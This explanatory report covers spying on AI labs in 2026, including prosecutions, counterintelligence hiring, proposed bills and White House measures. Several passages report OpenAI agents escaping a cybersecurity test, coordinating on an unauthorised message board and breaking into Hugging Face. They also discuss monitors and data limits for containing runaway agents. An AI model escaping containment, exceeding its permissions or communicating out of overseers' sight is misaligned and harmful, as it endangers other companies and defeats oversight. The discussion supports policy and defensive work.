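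D'iu entered the US illegally from Mexico, and his handlers allegedly recruited him over Telegram. Prosecutors say he photographed laptop screens at café tables near Palantir's offices in Palo Alto, and followed one woman's car for nearly 30 miles until she went to the police. His handlers also told him to leave his own laptop near the offices so they could connect to it remotely and collect information from employees nearby.

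In October the FBI searched his home. Agents found a notebook with ten addresses, at least five of which matched employees' homes, and files on at least three employees, covering their relatives, strengths and weaknesses. h.ua's *США висунули чотири обвинувачення росіянину Ігорю Д’ю у шпигунстві проти Palantir* (2026), a Ukrainian account, adds that they also found a forged US passport and other papers in the false name Hugo Landry Johns. D'iu has been in custody since 2 November, and the allegations have not been tested at trial.

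Hiring policies don't stop an outsider from photographing an employee's screen in a café. Access limits help a little, since employees can't expose documents they can't open. Routine precautions probably help most. The Korea Daily reports that leading labs require staff to use privacy screens on public transport and wipe their whiteboards. The paper misspells Alfozan's name and gets his age wrong, so its details need some caution, but a privacy screen is an obvious defence against someone with a camera at the next table.

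The files are more worrying than the photographs, because notes on someone's family and weaknesses look like preparation for recruiting or threatening that person. Anyone can be a target, including a citizen with a clean record. Anthropic also warns in its filing that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on its staff after they join. An employee under threat needs to be able to tell someone at work, and she is less likely to do so if the company treats people like her as suspects.

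### Nobody knows how many spies there are

The question in Sexton's headline is fair, but nobody has published an answer. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many foreign employees each lab has and how many of them are spies, and the second number is unknown.

Shortly before the recorder case became public, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said on a podcast that he was "90 percent" certain China had spies inside Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bhutia. This is the nearest thing to an estimate, but it measures only his confidence that such spies exist, not how many there are or whether they are foreign citizens.

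Prosecutions can't fill the gap, because they include only people who were caught. Those who weren't may have been more careful than Ding, whose theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" on the evidence at trial, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Investigators may also scrutinize foreign staff more closely, which would make foreigners a larger share of the cases than of the spies. Rates are also misleading for very small groups. Leavy (2026), in *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage*, wrote that Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, so charges against one person put the rate for the company's known Saudi staff at 100%.

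The policies can still be compared using invented numbers, chosen here to favor the people who distrust foreign staff. If a lab has 4,000 employees, half of them foreign, and 3 in 1,000 foreign employees pass on secrets compared with 1 in 1,000 citizens, then it has six foreign leakers and two who are citizens.

If the lab dismissed all its foreign staff, it would remove six of the eight leakers, or 75%, and lose 1,994 honest people. If it cut each employee's access to a fifth of its present level, all eight leakers would remain, but they could take about 80% less. In this example, then, limiting access protects slightly more than dismissing half the company.

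The comparison makes access limits look better than they are in one way, because a single important secret can matter more than a thousand trivial ones, and a leaker may be the person who needs that secret for work. It also makes dismissal look better than it is. A foreign intelligence service that couldn't place its own nationals would try harder to recruit citizens, as the Saudi official did with Abouammo. And the 1,994 honest people would keep working on AI, some of them at companies abroad, where they could legitimately use their experience. That could help a foreign rival more than the six leakers did.

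### What the labs do now

On 24 November the Financial Times described how the big technology companies are catching up with the threat of state espionage, and Constantin summarised the article the same day. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, put in turnstiles and "tented spaces", and placed private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans.

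| Company | Security staff | Controls on offices and information |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 counterintelligence hires in 2026, after 9 in 2025; an FBI veteran runs corporate security | Turnstiles, "tented spaces", separate meeting areas; briefings on how spies recruit |
| Anthropic | 33 counterintelligence hires in 2026, after 14 in 2025; recruits from US intelligence in "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff | Personnel vetting; more than one employee must authorise access to core datasets |
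| Meta | No count reported | A closed building for its Superintelligence Lab, which even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit |
| Google | No count reported | Facade, its monitoring system, since 2018 |
| Nvidia | 16 counterintelligence hires in 2026 | None reported |

The hiring figures come from the workforce data company Revelio Labs and were reported by Reuters and Ma (2026) in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*. They don't account for company size and may miss people who keep their job titles vague, as former intelligence officers sometimes do. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic have both increased this kind of hiring about 2.4 times in a year, and Anthropic started from a higher number.

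Nothing in the table suggests that OpenAI was unusually careless or unusually careful. The separate meeting areas are the measure most relevant to the recorder case, since they would make it harder for an engineer to walk into an executive room. It isn't clear whether OpenAI introduced them before or after its staff found the recorder. The company appointed the FBI veteran Aristedes Mahairas in August 2025, more than a year before the recorder was found, so it was paying some attention to spies well before the arrest.

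The Financial Times compared the two labs directly on 4 December. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below level 3 on the RAND scale, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. A lab at that level could not count on stopping an attack by a state, and one just below it may not be fully protected against its own staff either. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) also presented the finding as a problem at both companies. If the newspaper's sources are right, OpenAI protects its weights poorly, but not noticeably worse than Anthropic does.

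Monitoring staff also creates problems. Suppose the same imaginary lab, with eight leakers among 4,000 employees, had a monitoring system that flagged 90% of leakers and wrongly flagged only 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 207 people, about 200 of them honest. Investigators would have to clear those 200 without driving them out, and would be tempted to investigate people with foreign names first.

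Monitoring may also miss senior executives, and rules about junior foreign engineers don't address that risk. Nvidia made its 16 hires in the year that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job after admitting to an affair with a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board doesn't think the company lost secrets. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time security staff raise concerns, an executive "may already be emotionally invested and unwilling to listen".

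### The Cold War comparison

Leavy responded to Alfozan's arrest in an UnHerd article on 14 October. He argues that AI is dividing countries into those that build the technology and those that merely consume it, much as the nuclear age divided them by whether they had the bomb. Leavy admits that nobody yet knew Alfozan's motive. The "new front in espionage" in his headline was a guess, since prosecutors didn't make their allegations about the Saudi royal until four days later.

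Durns (2026) went further in *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley*, a Newsweek opinion piece of 6 December that responds mainly to the charges against D'iu and to the Nvidia affair. Durns, who directs a research centre on extremism, begins with a plaque that Moscow had just put up to Felix Dzerzhinsky, the first Soviet spymaster. He argues that Russia and China are fighting a new secret war, with Silicon Valley as the battlefield. He wants the US government to brief companies, think tanks and nonprofits about spies, and to loosen the rules that limit the FBI on university campuses. He acknowledges that those rules were a response to abuses during the student protests of the 1960s and 1970s, but he doesn't explain how to prevent new abuses.

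The comparison suits the D'iu case well. If the allegations are true, the Russian state paid and directed an agent against the staff of an American company because the company was helping Russia's enemy in a war. Apart from the use of Telegram, most of this would have been familiar to Soviet intelligence officers.

It fits the AI cases much less well. Durns doesn't mention OpenAI or Saudi Arabia, although the recorder allegation is the best-known claim of spying at a frontier lab. Saudi Arabia is a US partner, so a lab that organised its defences around Russia and China could easily have overlooked a Saudi approach.

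The Ding case is a bigger problem for the comparison, because a court examined whether a state was involved. Chhabria said the trial gave no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government or that he meant to give it trade secrets. At most, by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), which describes a man hoping to win government customers. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concluded that prosecutors had proved theft but not state involvement.

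Durns could answer that Ding's intentions matter less than where the secrets ended up. He cites a 2017 Chinese law that, as he describes it, obliges all citizens to help with spying when asked. A Chinese startup with Google's designs might have to hand them over regardless of its founder's plans. The US government still sees a threat. On 19 October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's startup and four other Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). A jury once found the link to the Chinese state proved, and an appeals court may restore the espionage counts.

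That is a good argument for keeping secrets away from Chinese companies, but a much weaker one for distrusting Chinese employees. Durns's reading of the law covers what Beijing may demand of its citizens, but not how often Beijing asks someone at an American lab or how often that person agrees.

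## What lawmakers and officials did

No lawmaker or government official seems to have publicly responded to the Reuters report by name in the month after it came out. No statement has surfaced from the congressional intelligence committees, the House committee on China, the White House or foreign governments, which had the most reason to react to a claim that foreign states could easily obtain an American lab's secrets. Congress and the White House did a lot about AI in the second half of 2026, but mostly in response to AI agents escaping from tests.

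This silence is only weak evidence that officials were unconcerned. Reuters published its report about the company's code repository on the day of the midterm elections, when few members of Congress had time to consider it. The intelligence committees also do much of their work in private, so a member who wanted answers from OpenAI could have asked for a closed briefing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

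Most lawmakers cite the July 2026 containment failure, in which OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI said the models were running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research prototype was mainly to blame.

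METR and Redwood did not investigate a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. That compromise may matter more for espionage than anything that happened at Hugging Face, because if AI agents could get into OpenAI's systems, a person with similar tools might have done so too.

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, argued in October that hundreds of incidents involving OpenAI's own agents, and possibly "tens of thousands", may have gone on for months without the company's staff noticing. If so, OpenAI could easily miss a careful spy as well.

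### Which events the officials were answering

Only the acts dated after 3 November could be responses to the Reuters report, and those of their sponsors who named an event named a different one.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Event or concern named | Espionage a stated reason? | What they asked for or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July, revised by 4 December | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, FRONTIER Act (Trahan alone leads the revision) | Oversight of the most advanced models | The July text covers theft of model weights by anyone | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, outside verifiers |
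| 9 September | Senator Blumenthal | Hugging Face break-in | No | Records and answers from OpenAI by 24 September |
| 10 September (reported) | Senator Hawley | Hugging Face break-in | No | Answers to 16 questions by 1 October |
| 18 September | Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler, American AI Security Act | The government's reliance on voluntary testing | No | A National Security Agency review before release |
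| 13 October | Senators Cantwell and Rounds | Models escaping from tests | No | Federal standards and independent testing |
| 29 October | Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar | OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers; Hugging Face | No | Protection for whistleblowers; answers by 13 November |
| 17 November | Senators Cantwell and Rounds | AI-assisted cyberattacks | No | A national effort on defensive AI |
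| 19 November | House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | No | Expert briefings and bipartisan bills |
| 19 November | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, SAFE AI Act outline | Models breaking out of tests | No | Federal safety requirements and emergency powers |
| 3 December | Senator Schiff, MONITOR Act | Dangers of the most advanced AI | Not in the headline or summary | Government approval before release |

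Richard Blumenthal came closest to critics' charge about spying, though he wrote about public safety rather than secrets. In his letter to Sam Altman, released with the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI seemed to be taking steps that "prioritize the performance and profit" of its models, knowing that this could harm the public. He objected to reported limits on the independent investigation and to changes that he said made OpenAI's newest model harder to audit.

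The twenty House Democrats mainly defended employees. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they objected to the dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with a researcher at Redwood. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but they say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. The Democrats also cited the staff warnings that The New York Times had reported in September, and complained that OpenAI had left these out of its reply to an earlier letter.

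Their demand conflicts with the one in the Reuters report. A lab that wants to stop leaks will want to know whom its researchers message, which frightens people who want to report a danger. Reuters' sources wanted tighter control of secrets, but any who still work at OpenAI may need the protection Casar's group was asking for, because they had talked to a reporter. An official body that staff could approach in confidence would ease the conflict, because they could then report a danger without breaking the company's rules.

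Cantwell and Rounds proposed the remedy closest to what Reuters' sources wanted, but they did so three weeks before the Reuters report. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, describes their letter of 13 October, the day the Justice Department announced the recorder case. They asked for standards that would also cover how well labs secure the computer systems they use to build and test their models, which would include the testing tools that Reuters' sources complained about. However, the dangers they listed were agents escaping, reaching outside systems or exceeding their permissions.

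The senators' second letter came two weeks after the Reuters report and had less to do with it than their first. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) says the senators were worried that AI finds software flaws faster than banks, hospitals and utilities can fix them. They mentioned the misuse of Chinese-developed models, but as tools for attacking others.

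*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the caucus has 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans, and that its founders cited the escapes of AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic as a reason for forming it. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, objected that AI companies regulate themselves even though their models have escaped from tests and hacked other firms.

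Some officials addressed AI theft in October, before the Reuters report. An intelligence chief warned about AI espionage, and a bill of 22 October dealt with rivals copying American models by asking them a great many questions and training their own models on the answers. Limiting what OpenAI's staff can read would not stop this kind of copying, because it requires no spy or break-in.

By December, events at Nvidia had pushed espionage much higher on the agenda. At House and Senate hearings, members questioned Jensen Huang about an alleged affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Huang said he had not known of any link to Chinese intelligence, or that her company was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a House Intelligence briefing was due the following week. After the hearings, politicians competed to show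 anger about spying in the AI industry. Their anger was about exported chips and one executive's security clearance, so Congress won't necessarily turn to code repositories next.

### What the bills would do about theft

The July text of the FRONTIER Act treats the theft of model weights as seriously as the loss of control over a model. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes a bill whose requirements increase with the size of the developer. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the cybersecurity of their model weights. The largest would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers.

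Developers would also have to report safety incidents to the government. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the text of the bill, counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident", even if the intruder copies nothing. The other kinds are loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to bypass controls in a way that makes such a risk much more likely.

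Applying that definition to OpenAI's known incidents shows how little of the Reuters report it covers.

| Incident | What the intruder or agent reached | A critical safety incident under the July text? |
|---|---|---|
| The theft of early 2023 | Staff discussions of OpenAI's technology | No |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Another company's systems | Almost certainly, as loss of control |
| Hacktron's entry, July 2026 | The monorepo | No, if it holds no weights, as OpenAI says |
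| The recorder, September 2026 | Possibly executives' conversations | No |

Reuters' sources mostly feared losing research secrets, and three of these four incidents could have exposed some. OpenAI would have had to report only the incident in which its own software attacked someone else.

The drafters have a reasonable defence. Weights are a specific set of files, so a company can usually tell whether someone accessed them. "Research secrets" could mean anything from a training method worth billions to an offhand remark about a failed experiment, and requiring companies to report every such leak would overwhelm the government with trivial reports.

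An amendment of 18 June, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), uses a broader definition. The dangers it covers include copying weights "or other nonpublic model information". It also names theft by a "covered nation", which in US law means China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Even this wording might not cover a training method that isn't a detail of any particular model. OpenAI's statement about its monorepo leaves the same gap.

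Protecting model weights is an old and fairly uncontroversial idea. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress had a section on cybersecurity standards for frontier developers. In June 2026, a House draft would have required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine how well companies protect their weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS of state and international rules for frontier AI, found that nearly all require some protection of weights and systems against unauthorised access.

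The main provision of the American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) full access to powerful models before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The NSA would test whether the models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would not necessarily learn who inside a lab can copy them, although the Act's title suggests a response to spying.

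The SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts and the revised FRONTIER Act, the three main bills of December, would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare them on testing, licensing, liability and the pace of development. MONITOR would require approval before release. SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies and set binding standards, while FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards. The comparison doesn't mention theft. Any of the three bills could include a clause on model weights that the newsletter's summary left out, but their supporters clearly aren't arguing about that.

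### What the White House asks of the labs

The Trump administration began with a voluntary approach. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, set up a framework in which labs could work with federal agencies on national security assessments, and explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing. It also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, which would help protect labs and others from hackers.

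The administration then reached an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on safety testing, but it had not published the text by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system and pointed out that outsiders didn't know which models it covers or who may see it. The public also can't tell whether the accord contains strict rules on protecting secrets. One argument for keeping such rules private is that a detailed list of required defences would help attackers know what to expect, but this better supports withholding the technical annexes than the whole agreement.

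In early December, the SI Force, the White House's AI task force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The auditors' instructions will determine whether they also check security, such as who can read a lab's code. An auditor hired to find out if models can escape will look at test environments and may never review code access.

The government's strictest action on access to a lab's models in 2026 was against Anthropic, months before the recorder case. On 12 June, according to Mills, the Commerce Department told the company it needed an export licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models, even to foreign nationals on its own staff in the United States. The department acted because of a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't cut off only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide.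 The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

This is a discouraging precedent for those who want to restrict foreign staff. The order covered two models for less than three weeks, and the company found it easier to deny everyone access than to sort people by nationality. A lab with time to prepare could do better, but it would need detailed records of who has access to what. With those records, it could give everyone only the access their work requires and wouldn't have to sort by nationality.

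### Controls that work against spies and runaway agents

Some controls on agents also stop spies, and in those cases the official focus on agents matters little. A runaway agent poses much the same problem for access rules as a dishonest employee, because both are already inside, have working credentials, and try things their tasks don't require.

| Control | Against a spy | Against a runaway agent |
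|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Yes | Yes |
| Fixing software flaws | Yes, if the spy needs to break in | Yes |
| Security reviews of testing tools | Yes | Yes |
| Blocking unapproved outside connections | Yes, for theft over the network | Yes |
| Limiting how much data can leave | Yes for weights, hardly at all for research secrets | Hardly at all |
| Monitoring activity | Sometimes | Sometimes |
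| Vetting staff, searching rooms for devices | Yes | No |
| Testing dangerous abilities before release | No | Yes |
| Emergency shutdown | No | Yes |

The two dangers can require different settings on the same equipment. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the lab lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the systems that hold them, a thief would need 200 days to get the whole model out, which gives the lab a good chance of noticing. The same limit would barely constrain an agent. If the 70,000 messages and files from July had averaged 10 kilobytes each, they would have totaled 0.7 gigabytes, well under one day's limit. A page describing a new training method would get through just as easily. To contain the agent, the lab has to restrict where data can go, which also helps against a spy who wants only that page.

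Monitoring has a similar problem, because a monitor tuned to catch AI agents may be poor at catching people. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in September that AI systems now do a large part of the monitoring of other AI systems. In late October, OpenAI said that when it ran its new monitors on a replay of the Hugging Face breach, they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is an easier test than a live attack, because the company already knew what it was looking for. An attack on another company by 700 agents is also much easier to notice than one engineer reading documents he has permission to open.

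The official proposals don't address physical spying like that in the recorder case. A device behind a television doesn't depend on a software flaw, and federal testing of models wouldn't find it. The remedies are locked doors, searches and the limits on employee access that security researchers called for after the arrest. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems to shut down. That power wouldn't stop spies or recover a copy of a model that someone had already taken.

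Some oversight could make models easier to steal. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators and the NSA's reviewers would all need access to unreleased models, so a foreign intelligence service would have more people to recruit and perhaps more copies to steal. Most of this risk would go away if the evaluators worked only on the lab's own machines, with permissions that expire. Barring them would remove all of it, but the public would then have to rely on the company's word.

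Secrecy has already limited oversight. Painter said OpenAI had invited METR to investigate the July break-in and that nondisclosure agreements stop researchers from discussing parts of what they learned. A competitor would probably want some of that information. But a lab can also use a real need for secrecy to hide something embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell whether it is doing so unless an independent party has seen everything.

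### Voluntary standards, binding rules and government help

Labs can agree on a voluntary standard quickly and change it easily, but a lab that slows down to protect its secrets still falls behind any domestic rival that doesn't. An accord could solve this if every lab signed it and kept to it. However, a lab that has signed doesn't know whether its rivals are quietly ignoring the terms, and it has good reason to suspect that they are.

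The best argument for binding rules with inspections is that they deal directly with competitive pressure. Campaigners have mostly argued that companies have broken trust. In a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". On espionage, one can reach the same conclusion without thinking badly of the companies, because sincere executives face the same competitive pressure.

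The main objection to binding rules is the delay before they take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in the middle of 2028. The July FRONTIER Act gave its regulator 180 days for its main rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). In either period, new AI models could make a rule that lists particular defences out of date before it applies. Hacktron's attack on OpenAI, for example, failed with one model and worked the next day with a newer one. A rule that requires a result, such as withstanding a hired team of attackers with a given budget and the latest models, would stay relevant for longer but cost more to check.

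Government help with counterintelligence could start sooner, and companies can't buy a substitute for it. A lab can't tell from its own records which foreign official is really an intelligence officer, and it can't get a warrant or make an arrest. Constantin reported that the head of Strider, an intelligence company, thinks big technology firms are now targets "in the same way" as countries.

The recorder case suggests this help can work, since federal agents arrested Alfozan nine days after OpenAI's staff found the device. But the FBI can't act on incidents it doesn't know about. OpenAI didn't tell it about the 2023 theft, and the July FRONTIER text wouldn't have required the company to report it. FBI help also wouldn't address the main complaint of Reuters' sources, that too many people can read the monorepo. OpenAI has to reduce that number itself.

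A fairly narrow rule would probably do more about those complaints than any of the three December bills as their sponsors describe them. Each frontier lab would identify its few most valuable methods, restrict who can read them, and report any theft of them to the government in confidence. The FBI would then hear about the next theft like the one in 2023, and no lab would lose ground to a domestic rival by complying. One drawback is that a list of a lab's most valuable secrets is the first thing a spy would want to steal, so the government should inspect the list at the lab rather than collect copies from every company in one office.
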